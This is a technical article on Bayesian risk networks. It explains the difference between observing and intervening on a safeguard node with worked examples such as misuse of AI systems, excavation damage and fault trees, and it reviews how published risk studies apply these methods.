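# Conditioning and intervening on safeguards in probabilistic risk networks

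## What does it mean to observe or to set a node in a risk network?

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities connected by arrows that never form a loop. Together with a probability table for each quantity, the graph defines a joint probability distribution over all of them. Engineers build such networks to estimate how likely an accident is, given what they know about equipment, people and surroundings. Some of the quantities in a risk network are usually safeguards, measures that should make harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter, a monitor or a rule about who gets access. An analyst can condition on a safeguard to estimate how likely harm is where the safeguard turns out to be on, or intervene on it to estimate how likely harm would be if someone turned it on. The two estimates can differ a good deal because people seldom switch safeguards on at random.

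Bayesian networks began as a language for updating beliefs. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia article written in 1997, traces them to models of reading comprehension in the late 1970s, which had to combine a reader's expectations about meaning with the evidence on the page. Pearl's 1985 paper with the same main title already described the arrows as direct causal influences, but all its calculations concern how new evidence spreads through the graph. Tools for reasoning about actions followed in the early 1990s. Goldszmidt and Pearl used the notation do(X = x) in 1992, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines published a general theorem on manipulated networks in 1993. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, which dates from 1994 but was posted in 2013, gave rules for deriving the effects of actions from partial knowledge. Engineering risk assessment adopted these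 tools late. *Exploiting Causal Reasoning to Improve the Quantitative Risk Assessment of Engineering Systems*, a University of Maryland dissertation, says that the use of Bayesian networks for risk decisions rests "solely on associative reasoning", that is, on conditioning, and *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) still treats causal inference as new to engineering.

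Researchers now propose using the same networks to model risks from AI. One advantage, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, is that a network can represent steps that depend on one another, such as the stages of a cyberattack, which simpler models often treat as independent. Another is that analysts can revise the network's estimates as evidence comes in from capability tests, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) or real incidents.

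### Nodes, arcs and tables

Each uncertain quantity is a node with a list of possible states. An arc is an arrow from one node, the parent, to another, the child. A node without parents is a root node. Pearl's standard illustration has five nodes: the season, whether it rains, whether a lawn sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet and whether the pavement is slippery. Arcs run from the season to rain and to the sprinkler, from rain and the sprinkler to wetness, and from wetness to slipperiness. No arc runs directly from the season to slipperiness, because in this example the season affects slipperiness only through intermediate conditions such as wetness.

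Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of the node's states for each combination of its parents' states. The table for a root node holds plain probabilities, there being no parents to depend on. For wetness the table has four rows: rain and sprinkler, rain alone, sprinkler alone, neither. To get the probability of any complete state of affairs, an analyst looks up the matching entry in each table and multiplies the entries together:

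P(x1, …, xn) = product over all i of P(xi | parents of xi)

The vertical bar reads "given", and the formula is called the factorisation of the network. Any joint distribution can be written as a product in which each quantity depends on all those listed before it. A Bayesian network also assumes that, once the states of a node's parents are known, the other earlier quantities add no information about that node. This assumption can greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. If each of the five nodes in the sprinkler example has two states, there are 32 combinations, and listing their probabilities takes 31 numbers, since the last follows from the total being 1. The network's tables take only eleven: one for the season, two each for rain and the sprinkler, four for wetness and two for slipperiness.

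This format has two limits. A node's table doubles in length with each additional two-state parent, so a node with ten of them needs 1,024 rows, which someone must fill in from data or expert judgement. And because the arrows cannot form a loop, a standard network cannot directly represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a safeguard and operators adapting to the attackers. Jackson and colleagues list both limits among the known weaknesses of a Bayesian network proposed for AI-enabled cyber threats.

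### The exposure example

A network with three nodes is enough to show the difference between conditioning and intervening. Suppose many organisations each run an AI system for a year. Exposure, E, is high if the system attracts a serious threat and low otherwise. The strict safeguard, S, is on or off. H is the event that serious misuse happens within the year. An arc runs from E to S because operators who face a greater threat are more likely to switch the safeguard on. Another runs from E to H because a greater threat brings more misuse, and a third runs from S to H because the safeguard stops some of that misuse.

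| Exposure | Probability of this exposure | Probability that the safeguard is on | Probability of misuse, safeguard on | Probability of misuse, safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

These numbers are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The safeguard halves the probability of misuse at either exposure level. Misuse is ten times as likely under high exposure as under low, with or without the safeguard.

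This network factorises as P(E, S, H) = P(E) × P(S | E) × P(H | E, S). An organisation with low exposure, the safeguard off and no misuse therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.63. Listing the probabilities of all eight such combinations takes seven numbers, and the tables also need seven, so the graph does not reduce how many numbers are needed. It also assumes no independence, since an arrow joins every pair of nodes, so it is useful in this example only for the direction of its arrows. *Causal Structural Modeling of Survey Questionnaires via a Bootstrapped Ordinal Bayesian Network* points out that the arrows of a Bayesian network carry no physical meaning by default. In the exposure example we stipulate that they are causal, so each table gives the rule by which a node responds to its parents, which is called the node's mechanism.

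### Seeing the safeguard on, and turning it on

Suppose an analyst picks one of these organisations and learns that its safeguard is on. The safeguard halves the probability of misuse, whatever the exposure. But the analyst has also learned something about the exposure. Operators under high threat have the safeguard on nine times in ten and the others only two times in ten, so high exposure is now more probable than the 0.2 it started at, and high exposure means more misuse. Bayes' rule takes account of all this at once:

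P(H | S = on) = P(H and S = on) / P(S = on)

Both terms on the right are sums of products of table entries. This calculation is called observing a node, or conditioning on it. The analyst learns the node's state and updates the probabilities of every other node, both along the arrows and against them.

Now suppose that a head office turns the safeguard on in one organisation without considering the threat there. The safeguard still halves the probability of misuse at each level of exposure. But because head office turned it on, its state no longer gives any information about exposure, and the probability of high exposure stays at 0.2. Forcing a node into a state from outside in this way is called setting the node, or intervening on it. The probability of misuse when someone sets the safeguard on is written P(H | do(S = on)). The analyst computes it by graph surgery, which means deleting the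 arcs into S, fixing its state and leaving the other tables unchanged. The safeguard effect is the difference, or the ratio, between P(H | do(S = on)) and P(H | do(S = off)).

Pearl draws the same contrast with the sprinkler. Someone who sees it running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on may infer neither. His barometer example shows why ordinary probability cannot express this difference. "The barometer reads x" and "I set the barometer to x" describe the same state of the instrument, so a person who conditions on that state must draw the same conclusion about an approaching storm from either report, which nobody would do. A joint distribution is enough to compute how beliefs should change after any possible observation, but Pearl argues that it is not enough to determine how they should change after an action.

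An assumption about mechanisms fills the gap. In his account, an elementary action overrules one mechanism and leaves the others working as before. The head office overrules the operators' habit of reacting to threats, but it does not change the threats or how misuse depends on exposure and safeguard. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* calls interventions "ideal" only if they change just the variable they target. Real interventions may not meet that condition, and the do notation on its own does not show when they fail to.

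An analyst could also represent an intervention with ordinary conditioning by adding the action as another node. In the barometer network, the analyst would add a node for "squeezing the barometer" and condition on it. Influence diagrams, an older graphical tool for decision analysis, work this way. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, similarly describe the distinction as one between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Pearl objects to the extra nodes mostly on practical grounds, because modellers would have to foresee every action that anyone might contemplate. To diagnose a faulty circuit, they would need a node for replacing each component, although the circuit diagram already contains what is needed to predict the result. With do(·), an analyst can ask about the effect of setting any node already in the graph.

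Which probability to use depends on the question. An insurer setting a premium for an organisation that chose to run the safeguard, and knowing nothing else about it, needs P(H | S = on), because the organisation's choice is a clue about its exposure. A manager deciding whether to impose the safeguard needs P(H | do(S = on)) and P(H | do(S = off)). Pearl places the first kind of query, association, at the bottom of what he calls a ladder, and the second kind, intervention, above it. At the top are counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different.

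The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse observing a node with intervening on it. In Netica, a widely used program for Bayesian networks, a user who knows a node's state sets that state to 100%, which is observing even though "set" suggests intervening. *Examining Bayesian network modeling in identification of dangerous driving behavior* reports a similar observation, in which entering a raised risk level for abrupt acceleration and braking increased the network's figure for existing risk from 38.5% to 57.7%. This result describes drivers who are found to drive abruptly. It doesn't show, without further argument, how much a device that prevents abrupt driving would help. The same paper uses "causal inference" for working back from an outcome to its likely causes, which is also conditioning. Other software distinguishes the two operations. For example, the documentation for bnlearn,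 a package for the statistical language R, describes a separate intervention command that removes the arcs into the chosen node.

### Confounders

The two answers differ in this example because the exposure node is a confounder, a common cause of the safeguard's state and of the harm. *Causal Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives a familiar medical example. Nicotine-stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but washing one's hands does nothing to prevent the disease. The statistician Ronald Fisher once suggested, wrongly, that smoking was like the stained fingers, and that some other factor caused both the habit and the cancer. If he had been right, as Hausman (2010) explains in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, smokers would still have had more cancer than non-smokers, but making people smoke or stopping them would not have changed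 cancer rates.

Fisher's hypothesis describes a pure confounder, where a common cause has an arc to each of two nodes and no arc joins those two. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, in this case, the value set on one of the two nodes does not affect the probabilities of the other, since no arc carries an influence between them. Observing one node, however, can shift the probabilities of the common cause and, through it, those of the other node.

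Safety work has many milder cases, in which a measure has some effect but a common cause is also present. Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth (2022), in *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety*, contrast two statements about digging near buried pipes and cables. The first is that damage is expected with probability 0.5 when an untrained excavator is seen at work. The second is that training an excavator cuts the expected damage by 50%. Both figures are illustrative. A company that trains its crews may also keep better maps of what lies underground, in which case the maps account for part of the gap between trained and untrained crews. The confounder then makes training look more effective than it is, since the careful companies would have had fewer accidents anyway. In the exposure example, the confounder makes the safeguard look less effective than it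 is, because the organisations with the safeguard on include most of those that face a serious threat. The safeguard lowers the group's rate of misuse, but the concentration of threatened organisations raises it.

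## How far can the observed effect of a safeguard be from its real effect?

In the exposure example, the concentration of threatened organisations outweighs the protection that the safeguard gives them. Of all organisations, 18% have high exposure and the safeguard on (0.2 × 0.9), and 16% have low exposure and the safeguard on (0.8 × 0.2). That makes 34% with the safeguard on. A little over half of these, 52.9%, face high exposure, compared with 20% of organisations in general. Their rate of misuse is

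P(H | S = on) = (0.18 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.005) / 0.34 = 2.88%

The other 66% consist of 2% with high exposure and 64% with low exposure. They have no safeguard running, but hardly any of them face a serious threat, so their rate is lower:

P(H | S = off) = (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.64 × 0.01) / 0.66 = 1.27%

An analyst who treated the ratio of these two figures as the safeguard's effect would report that the safeguard multiplies the risk of misuse by 2.26.

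Graph surgery gives the opposite result, because the share of organisations facing high exposure stays at 20% whichever way the safeguard is set:

P(H | do(S = on)) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 1.4%

P(H | do(S = off)) = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 2.8%

| Calculation | Share facing high exposure | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard observed on | 52.9% | 2.88% |
| Safeguard observed off | 3.0% | 1.27% |
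| Safeguard set on | 20% | 1.40% |
| Safeguard set off | 20% | 2.80% |

The safeguard halves the risk, as the original table implied, but making it compulsory would cut today's rate of misuse by only 23%, from 1.82% to 1.4%. The halving compares a world where every organisation has the safeguard with one where none does, and today some organisations already use it. These users make up only a third of organisations, but they include nine in ten of those under serious threat, and they already account for 70% of the reduction that the safeguard could achieve. Most of the organisations that a mandate would add have little misuse to prevent.

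### The formula behind the surgery

The network in the exposure example factorises as P(e) × P(s | e) × P(h | e, s), where small letters stand for particular states. The middle term describes how operators decide whether to switch the safeguard on. When head office decides for them, that term no longer applies, and the analyst drops it:

P(e, h | do(S = s)) = P(e) × P(h | e, s)

This is the truncated factorisation. In a larger network the analyst multiplies the entries from every table except that of the node being set:

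P(x1, …, xn | do(Xj = s)) = product over all i other than j of P(xi | parents of xi)

The formula holds for combinations in which Xj has the state s, and all other combinations get probability zero. *Causal Queries from Observational Data in Biological Systems via Bayesian Networks* (2018) describes the same procedure as deleting the node's table, then inserting the chosen state wherever the node appears as a parent in another table. To set two safeguards at once, the analyst deletes both of their tables.

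Adding up the truncated factorisation over the levels of exposure gives the probability of harm alone:

P(h | do(S = s)) = sum over e of P(h | s, e) × P(e)

Statisticians call this the adjustment formula. Ordinary conditioning leads to a sum that looks almost the same:

P(h | S = s) = sum over e of P(h | s, e) × P(e | s)

Both formulas average the same probabilities of harm and differ only in the weights. An analyst who reads an observed difference as an effect has used P(e | s), the distribution of exposure among organisations with the safeguard in state s, in place of P(e), the distribution among all organisations. By Bayes' rule, P(e | s) equals P(e) multiplied by P(s | e) / P(s). For high exposure and the safeguard on, that multiplier is 0.9 / 0.34, or about 2.6, which raises the weight on high exposure from 20% to 52.9%. If organisations adopted the safeguard at the same rate whatever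 their exposure, the multiplier would be 1 and the observed difference would equal the real effect.

*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) uses this discrepancy to define confounding. The effect of one variable on another is confounded whenever observing the first and setting it give different probabilities for the second. The formula works in networks of any size. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) derives a version in which the analyst averages over the parents of the node being set and can ignore the rest of the graph, which it calls adjusting for the direct causes. Averaging over other sets of variables sometimes works too, and the back-door criterion identifies those sets.

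The adjustment formula contains no do(·) on its right-hand side, so an analyst can evaluate it with a spreadsheet or a program that only conditions. Filtering a spreadsheet to the rows where the safeguard was on is conditioning, and no filter can turn it into an intervention. *Causal Queries from Observational Data in Biological Systems via Bayesian Networks* points out that nobody can intervene on samples that have already been drawn. But the analyst can calculate the rate of harm separately for each level of exposure, then average those rates, weighting each by the share of all organisations at that level. In the exposure example, this gives 1.4% and 2.8%, the same rates as surgery.

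### Simpson's paradox

At each level of exposure, organisations with the safeguard on have half the misuse rate of those with it off. When the levels are pooled, organisations with the safeguard on have more than twice the misuse rate. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951. The two results are consistent because the pooled rates average the levels with different weights, but it is difficult to decide which comparison to act on.

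The probabilities alone cannot settle that. Suppose the arc between exposure and safeguard ran the other way, because a conspicuously strict safeguard attracts skilled attackers who would otherwise have ignored the system. In this new network, the safeguard has a 34% chance of being on, and the chance of high exposure is 52.9% when it is on and 3.0% when it is off. The misuse table stays the same. All eight combinations of exposure, safeguard and misuse then have the same probabilities as before, apart from rounding, so no data on these three quantities could distinguish the two networks.

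The two networks support opposite decisions, however. In the new network the safeguard is a root node, so surgery has no arcs to delete, and the probability of misuse is 2.88% with the safeguard set on and 1.27% with it set off. The safeguard would still halve misuse at a given level of exposure, but it would draw in so many attackers that misuse more than doubled overall. The pooled comparison would be the right one, and adjusting for exposure would hide the damage. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* makes the general point that two causal models can generate the same joint distribution, so predicting the result of an action takes information that the distribution doesn't contain (in this example, the direction of one arc).

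### A safeguard that careful developers adopt

The confounder in the exposure example makes a good safeguard look harmful. A different pattern of adoption can make a weak safeguard look excellent. Suppose that half of all AI developers are careful, and that careful developers are much more likely to adopt some new safeguard. They also test more, hire better security staff and respond faster when something goes wrong, so they cause less harm with or without it. These numbers, too, are invented:

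| Developer | Share of developers | Probability of adopting | Probability of harm, with safeguard | Probability of harm, without safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Other | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6% | 4.0% |

The safeguard reduces harm by a tenth for either kind of developer. But nine in ten adopters are careful, and nine in ten non-adopters are not, so the observed rates are

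P(H | S = on) = 0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 3.6% = 1.17%

P(H | S = off) = 0.1 × 1.0% + 0.9 × 4.0% = 3.70%

Adopters have a 68% lower rate of harm than non-adopters. Setting the safeguard by intervention keeps the mix of developers at half and half, so the rate of harm is 2.25% with the safeguard and 2.5% without it, a 10% reduction.

Suppose a regulator sees the 68% reduction and makes the safeguard compulsory. The rate of harm across all developers is now about 2.4%. If the regulator expects every developer to reach the adopters' rate of 1.17%, the expected drop in harm is about half. Harm would fall only to 2.25%, a drop of less than 8%. This mistake is probably harder to catch than the reversal in the exposure example. People who read that a safeguard doubles misuse tend to look for another explanation, but a 68% reduction is roughly what the safeguard's designers hoped for. Carefulness is also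 harder to record than exposure, and analysts cannot directly adjust for an unmeasured confounder.

### How large the gap can become

In both examples the safeguard changes the risk by the same factor for everyone, which makes it possible to calculate how far the observed ratio can stray. Call an organisation's baseline risk the probability of harm it would have with the safeguard off. Then

observed ratio = true ratio × (average baseline risk of users / average baseline risk of non-users)

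For the careful developers, the average baseline risk is 1.3% among adopters and 3.7% among the rest, so the observed ratio is 0.32 although the true ratio is 0.9. In the exposure example, the averages are 5.76% and 1.27%, so the observed ratio is 2.26 although the true ratio is 0.5.

An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so if the confounder changes baseline risk by a factor of at most k, the observed ratio must lie between the true ratio divided by k and the true ratio multiplied by k. High exposure raises the risk of misuse tenfold, so a safeguard that halves the risk could appear to do anything from reducing it by 95% to multiplying it by five. The ends of this range require almost all threatened organisations to be users and almost all others to be non-users, or the reverse. This safeguard would appear to increase risk if users had more than twice the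 baseline risk of non-users, which takes much less sorting.

The observed data can also show no effect when the safeguard has one. In the exposure example, if 67% of organisations with low exposure ran the safeguard instead of 20%, and the other numbers stayed the same, the observed rate of misuse would be 1.63% with the safeguard on or off. The safeguard would still halve the risk, but an analyst comparing the two groups would find no difference.

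A worked example in the bnlearn documentation shows the opposite error, in which a node appears to have an effect but has none. In its network of ten numerical nodes, X8 does not influence X9, but both depend on X7. The probability that X9 is below 3 is about 0.13 if the user observes that X8 is 6.9, an unusually high value, but about 0.46 if the user sets X8 to 6.9. Observing a high X8 suggests that X7 is also high, and a high X7 raises X9. Setting X8 gives no information about X7, so the probabilities for X9 do not change.

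A confounder that fully determines both nodes produces the widest gap. A proof in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* uses a hidden variable that is 1 with probability p and passes its value to two others. Observing that one of these is 1 makes it certain that the other is 1, while setting it to 1 leaves the other's probability of being 1 at p. The gap is therefore 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small.

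### Intervening as conditioning on a switch

Adding the action to the network as an extra node and conditioning on that node gives the same numbers as graph surgery. Glymour and Meek came to this idea through a dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how probable good outcomes are given that someone performs it, while causal decision theorists judge it by what it causes. They disagree over Newcomb-like problems, in which an act is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't cause it. Glymour and Meek argued that much of this debate is misplaced because it depends on the distinction between an event and an action that brings it about. Hitchcock (2016), in *Conditioning, intervening*, reads them as recommending that causal decision theory be understood in terms of interventions, and extends the analysis to decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers.

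For the exposure example, the construction adds one root node, a switch A, with an arc into the safeguard. The switch has three states: leave the operators alone, force the safeguard on, or force it off. The safeguard's table then becomes:

| Switch | Exposure | Probability that the safeguard is on |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | High | 0.9 |
| Leave alone | Low | 0.2 |
| Force on | High or low | 1 |
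| Force off | High or low | 0 |

With the switch at "leave alone", this is the original network. Suppose instead that the analyst conditions on "force on". The safeguard is then certainly on, and

P(h | A = force on) = sum over e of P(h | S = on, e) × P(e | A = force on)

The switch and exposure are separate root nodes, connected only through things they both influence, so learning the switch's position gives no information about exposure. P(e | A = force on) therefore equals P(e), so the sum becomes the adjustment formula and gives 1.4%. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues say in a footnote to their 2022 paper on accident analysis that a Boolean switch like this gives results equivalent to removing the arcs.

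The analyst has to condition on the switch, because conditioning on the safeguard alone mixes organisations that were forced to use it with organisations that chose to. Suppose head office forces the safeguard on in a randomly chosen tenth of organisations and lets the rest choose. The rate of misuse among all organisations with the safeguard on is then 2.52%. This is neither the rate among voluntary users, which the insurer wants, nor the rate under a mandate, which the manager wants.

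The construction also depends on the switch having no parents. If head office forces the safeguard on where it has heard of threats, an arc runs from exposure to the switch, and conditioning on "force on" raises the probability of high exposure, just as conditioning on the safeguard did. A randomised controlled trial removes this arc by setting the switch at random. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* suggests reading the do notation as the distribution in a randomised trial, conditioned on the treatment someone received.

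### What published risk studies do

Ruiz-Tagle and Groth note in *Comparing the risk of third-party excavation damage* (2024) that risk analysts mostly condition. Conditioning suits the many questions in risk assessment about what to expect and where to look for trouble. It becomes a mistake when an analyst sets a safeguard node that has parents to 100% in the software and reports the resulting change in the probability of harm as the safeguard's effect, without showing that the parents make no difference.

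*Selecting Strategies to Reduce High-Risk Unsafe Work Behaviors* (Ghasemi, Kalatpour and colleagues, 2017) comes close to this description. Trained observers made about 1,960 observations of workers at a power plant construction site in Iran over roughly five weeks, and classed 24.8% of the behaviour as unsafe enough to cause immediate serious injury. Three safety experts drew the network, and the researchers used Netica to estimate its probability tables from the observations. When they entered the highest level of training, five or more safety courses, the probability of unsafe behaviour fell to 12.3%. The paper concludes that holding more courses could reduce the rate to as low as 12.3%.

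Training was not a root node in this network. The researchers had drawn an arc to it from previous accidents, because the company requires workers who have had an accident to take more courses. They therefore claimed an effect from a conditional probability even though their own graph contained a possible confounder. Previous accidents probably bias the comparison against training, as in the exposure example, because workers who had had a major accident behaved unsafely about a third more often than average, and the company sends these workers on courses. Correcting for this might make training look better, but likely only slightly, since only about 4% of workers had had a major accident and previous accidents ranked sixth among the eight influences that the study compared.

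Length of service may matter more. Workers with over five years' experience behaved unsafely about 23% less often than average, and they have had more time to attend courses, so some of the apparent benefit of training could be due to experience. Surgery would remove this bias only if the network had an arc from experience to training. Ghasemi and colleagues did include accident history as a confounder, and they could have corrected for it in Netica without an intervention command. They would have entered the top training level with each of the three accident histories in turn, then averaged the results, weighting each by how common that history is among all workers.

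For *Assessing the impact of AI-enabled BIM digital twins on construction risks*, Albtoush, Aldiabat Al-Btoosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 600 construction practitioners in Jordan about AI tools linked to digital models of buildings. The practitioners estimated the probability of long delays and cost overruns with and without the tools, and the researchers pooled the answers into a Bayesian network. The paper presents the resulting reductions in probability as optimistic expert beliefs, not measured effects, so they don't count as an error of conditioning.

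Probabilities elicited from experts can carry the same ambiguity, though. An expert asked for the risk of delay "with" a tool may imagine an ordinary project that receives it, which is the intervention, or may think of the projects known to use such tools. In Jordan, digital building models are found mainly in large design offices and flagship projects, according to Albtoush and colleagues. Projects like these may well run to schedule more often for other reasons. If the experts' estimates include this confounding, the network can give a confounded answer even though the safeguard is a root node. Interviewers could make this less likely by describing one project and asking what would change if someone added the tool to it.

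*Examining Bayesian network modeling in identification of dangerous driving behavior* uses an algorithm to learn the network's arrows from vehicle movements on a Los Angeles motorway. The purpose was to recognise dangerous driving, and conditioning is the right calculation for that wherever the node sits in the graph.

Some engineers do model interventions. *Exploiting the Capabilities of Bayesian Networks for Engineering Risk Assessment* (Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez Droguett and Groth, 2021) sets out the mathematics of interventions for risk analysts and a framework for applying it. The paper illustrates the framework with damage to natural gas pipelines by third parties, people who dig near a pipe but don't work for the company that manages it. Such digging causes more than a fifth of pipeline incidents in the United States, and from 2016 to 2022 it led to 11 deaths and 36 injuries, according to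 figures that Ruiz-Tagle and Groth cite from the federal pipeline regulator.

The case study asked how well new excavation practices would work, which is a question about setting nodes. The dissertation *Exploiting Causal Reasoning to Improve the Quantitative Risk Assessment of Engineering Systems* describes the answers as "unbiased causal insights", which is true if the graph is right. Surgery removes the influence of common causes that the analyst has drawn, but not of any the analyst left out. In their later work on hydrogen pipelines, Ruiz-Tagle and Groth explicitly assume that each parent in a causal Bayesian network causes its child. They had a good deal of evidence for their tables, including over 7,000 damage reports from one utility, but such reports don't establish which way the arrows point.

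Software is no longer much of an obstacle to computing interventions, which both bnlearn and the commercial program GeNIe can perform. *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors* (2024) uses GeNIe to simulate changes in risk factors for diabetes. *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) tabulates both kinds of probability for attacks on a car's infotainment system. Its stated reason is that a threat can be very probable and still have little causal influence on whether the system is compromised.

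Like both of these studies, *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* intervenes on hazards, in this case to examine how a perception system comes to miss objects. Of the pairs of conditions it forced, heavy occlusion with dense traffic had the largest effect, mainly because the two conditions disable separate inputs to the component that combines those inputs by majority vote. The paper concludes that engineers should improve that component. Such a calculation can show where a safeguard is worth having, but to estimate how much harm a particular safeguard would prevent, the engineers would still have to add a node for it, with arcs and tables that describe what it changes.

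## When do observing and setting give the same answer?

Observing and setting a safeguard give the same answer when the reasons for its state are connected with harm only through the safeguard. To check this, an analyst looks for back-door paths, which are chains of arcs between the safeguard and the harm that begin with an arrow into the safeguard, whichever way the other arrows point. The exposure example has one, S ← E → H, and it is open because learning that the safeguard is on changes the probability of high exposure and, through it, the probability of misuse.

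An analyst can close such a path by conditioning on a node along it. The back-door criterion specifies which sets of nodes are enough. A set Z satisfies the criterion if it meets two conditions:

- No node in Z is a descendant of the safeguard, meaning a node that lies downstream of it along the arrows.
- Z blocks every back-door path between the safeguard and the harm.

A node on a path is a collider if two of the path's arrows meet head to head there. Z blocks a path if it contains a node on the path that is not a collider. A collider also blocks the path if neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. When Z satisfies the criterion, the adjustment formula, with Z in place of exposure, gives the result of setting the safeguard. When the empty set satisfies it, there is nothing to average over, so P(H | S = on) equals P(H | do(S = on)).

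In the exposure example, exposure alone satisfies the criterion and the empty set does not. An analyst who knows an organisation's exposure therefore does not need to ask who turned the safeguard on. Under high exposure, the probability of misuse with the safeguard on is 5%, whether the operator or head office turned it on. Pearl derives the general result that an analyst who knows the states of a node's parents does not need to find out whether someone set the node.

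A root safeguard has no back-door paths, so observing it and setting it always give the same answer. The strict safeguard that attracted attackers was a root. Exposure was its descendant, so the first condition of the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for exposure in that network.

Suppose instead that head office allocates the safeguard to half of the organisations by lottery, and operators cannot override the result. As in a randomised trial, an arrow from the lottery to the safeguard replaces the one from exposure. The lottery directly affects only the safeguard, so the new arrow creates no other path between the safeguard and misuse. The winners' rate of misuse is therefore 1.4%, the same as the figure from graph surgery. Randomised tests of AI safeguards rely on this match between observing and setting.

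The lottery also shows that a safeguard can have parents without causing a problem. If a vendor installs a safeguard for its customers in alphabetical order, a customer's name influences whether it has the safeguard this month but is otherwise unrelated to misuse. Pearl gives the general condition that observing and setting agree if the safeguard's parents don't help predict the harm once the safeguard's state is known. To test this on a graph, the analyst deletes the arrows that leave the safeguard and checks whether any open path from it to the harm remains. The two answers may also agree by coincidence, for instance when the effects of two confounders cancel, but a small change in one probability table would then make them differ.

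Selecting the data can also make observing and setting give different answers. Suppose that large organisations are more likely to run the safeguard, that threatened organisations suffer more misuse, and that size and threat are unrelated. A regulator audits organisations that are large or threatened. The audit is a collider that blocks the path S ← size → audit ← threat → H, so observing and setting agree across all organisations. An analyst who has data only on audited organisations has conditioned on the collider, which opens the path. A small organisation that gets audited must be under threat, and small organisations are less likely to have the safeguard, so the safeguard will look better than it is among audited organisations.

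### Decision nodes

Influence diagrams avoid the error by representing the choice as a decision node, which lists the options but has no probability table. Uncertain quantities are chance nodes, which do have probability tables, and value nodes score the outcomes. A decision node needs no table because the analyst works out the expected result of each option and recommends one, rather than trying to predict the choice. An arrow into a decision node means only that the decision maker will know the parent's state before choosing.

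Suppose a manager's decision replaces the safeguard node in the exposure example. If the manager decides without knowing the exposure, no arrow enters the decision node, and the options give rates of 1.4% and 2.8%. If the manager learns the exposure first, an arrow runs from exposure to the decision, which creates a back-door path. The analyst blocks this path by comparing the options separately at each level of exposure. For example, the manager could turn the safeguard on only under high exposure, which would give an overall rate of 1.8%.

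The method requires that the manager choose freely, and that the choice depend on nothing relevant to harm except what the diagram shows. It fails when the probabilities come from other people's choices. Suppose an analyst leaves exposure out of the diagram and takes the probability of misuse from the records of organisations that made their own choices about the safeguard. The analyst will enter 2.88% with the safeguard and 1.27% without it, and leaving the safeguard off will look better in the diagram. Exposure still confounds these figures, even though the decision node has no parents. Pearl criticised the literature on influence diagrams for refusing to interpret the arrows as causal, when most decision analysts assumed in practice that they were. An analyst who actually read the arrows as non-causal would have no grounds for rejecting the two figures.

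### Fault trees and importance measures

Nuclear engineers estimate accident risk mainly with fault trees. A fault tree traces an unwanted top event, such as a loss of cooling, through AND and OR gates to basic events, such as a pump failing to start. Each basic event has a probability, and in the simplest trees these events are independent. In a Bayesian network, the basic events would be root nodes, and the gates would be nodes whose probability tables contain only zeros and ones. Root nodes have no back-door paths, so an analyst who marks a basic event as having occurred gets the same answer whether someone found the component broken or removed it.

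This is why engineers can use importance measures without saying which of the two they mean. Two common measures are

risk achievement worth = P(top event | component failed) / P(top event)

risk reduction worth = P(top event) / P(top event | component working)

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would rise without the component, and risk reduction worth is the factor by which it would fall if the component never failed. Multiplying the two gives the ratio of the risk with the component failed to the risk with it working. If the component is a safeguard and a root node, this ratio is the safeguard effect.

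Take a generator that fails with probability 0.006 and a pump that fails with probability 0.002, the values that O’Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, assume for a cooling system. The pump needs the generator, so cooling fails if either does:

P(top event) = 1 − 0.994 × 0.998 = 0.80%

An engineer who sees that the generator is working computes the remaining risk by Bayes' rule as (0.994 × 0.002) / 0.994, or 0.2%. The 0.994 cancels because the pump's failure is assumed in the tree to be independent of the generator's. An engineer who makes the generator perfectly reliable sets its failure probability to zero and also gets 0.2%. The risk reduction worth is about 4 in both cases. If the generator fails, cooling is certain to fail, whether the generator's failure is observed or set, so the risk achievement worth is 125 in both cases too.

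Observing and setting can still give different answers higher up the tree, where two gates share a basic event. Suppose the same generator feeds a second pump, and call each pump together with its power supply a train. If an operator finds the first train dead, the probability that the second is also dead rises from 0.8% to 75%, because generator failure is the most likely explanation. It stays at 0.8% if the operator shuts the first train down on purpose, since doing so reveals nothing about the generator. The common cause is easy to spot here because the generator is in the tree.

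### Two diesel generators

Many common causes are not in the tree. Redundant machines often have the same maintenance crew, procedures and suppliers. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *A General Cause Based Methodology*, give the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, where all three engines failed after losing oil because mechanics had installed parts without their seals, contrary to procedure. When a single cause disables several components within the period they are needed, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They usually add such failures to the tree as extra basic events, with probabilities estimated from past failures of similar equipment.

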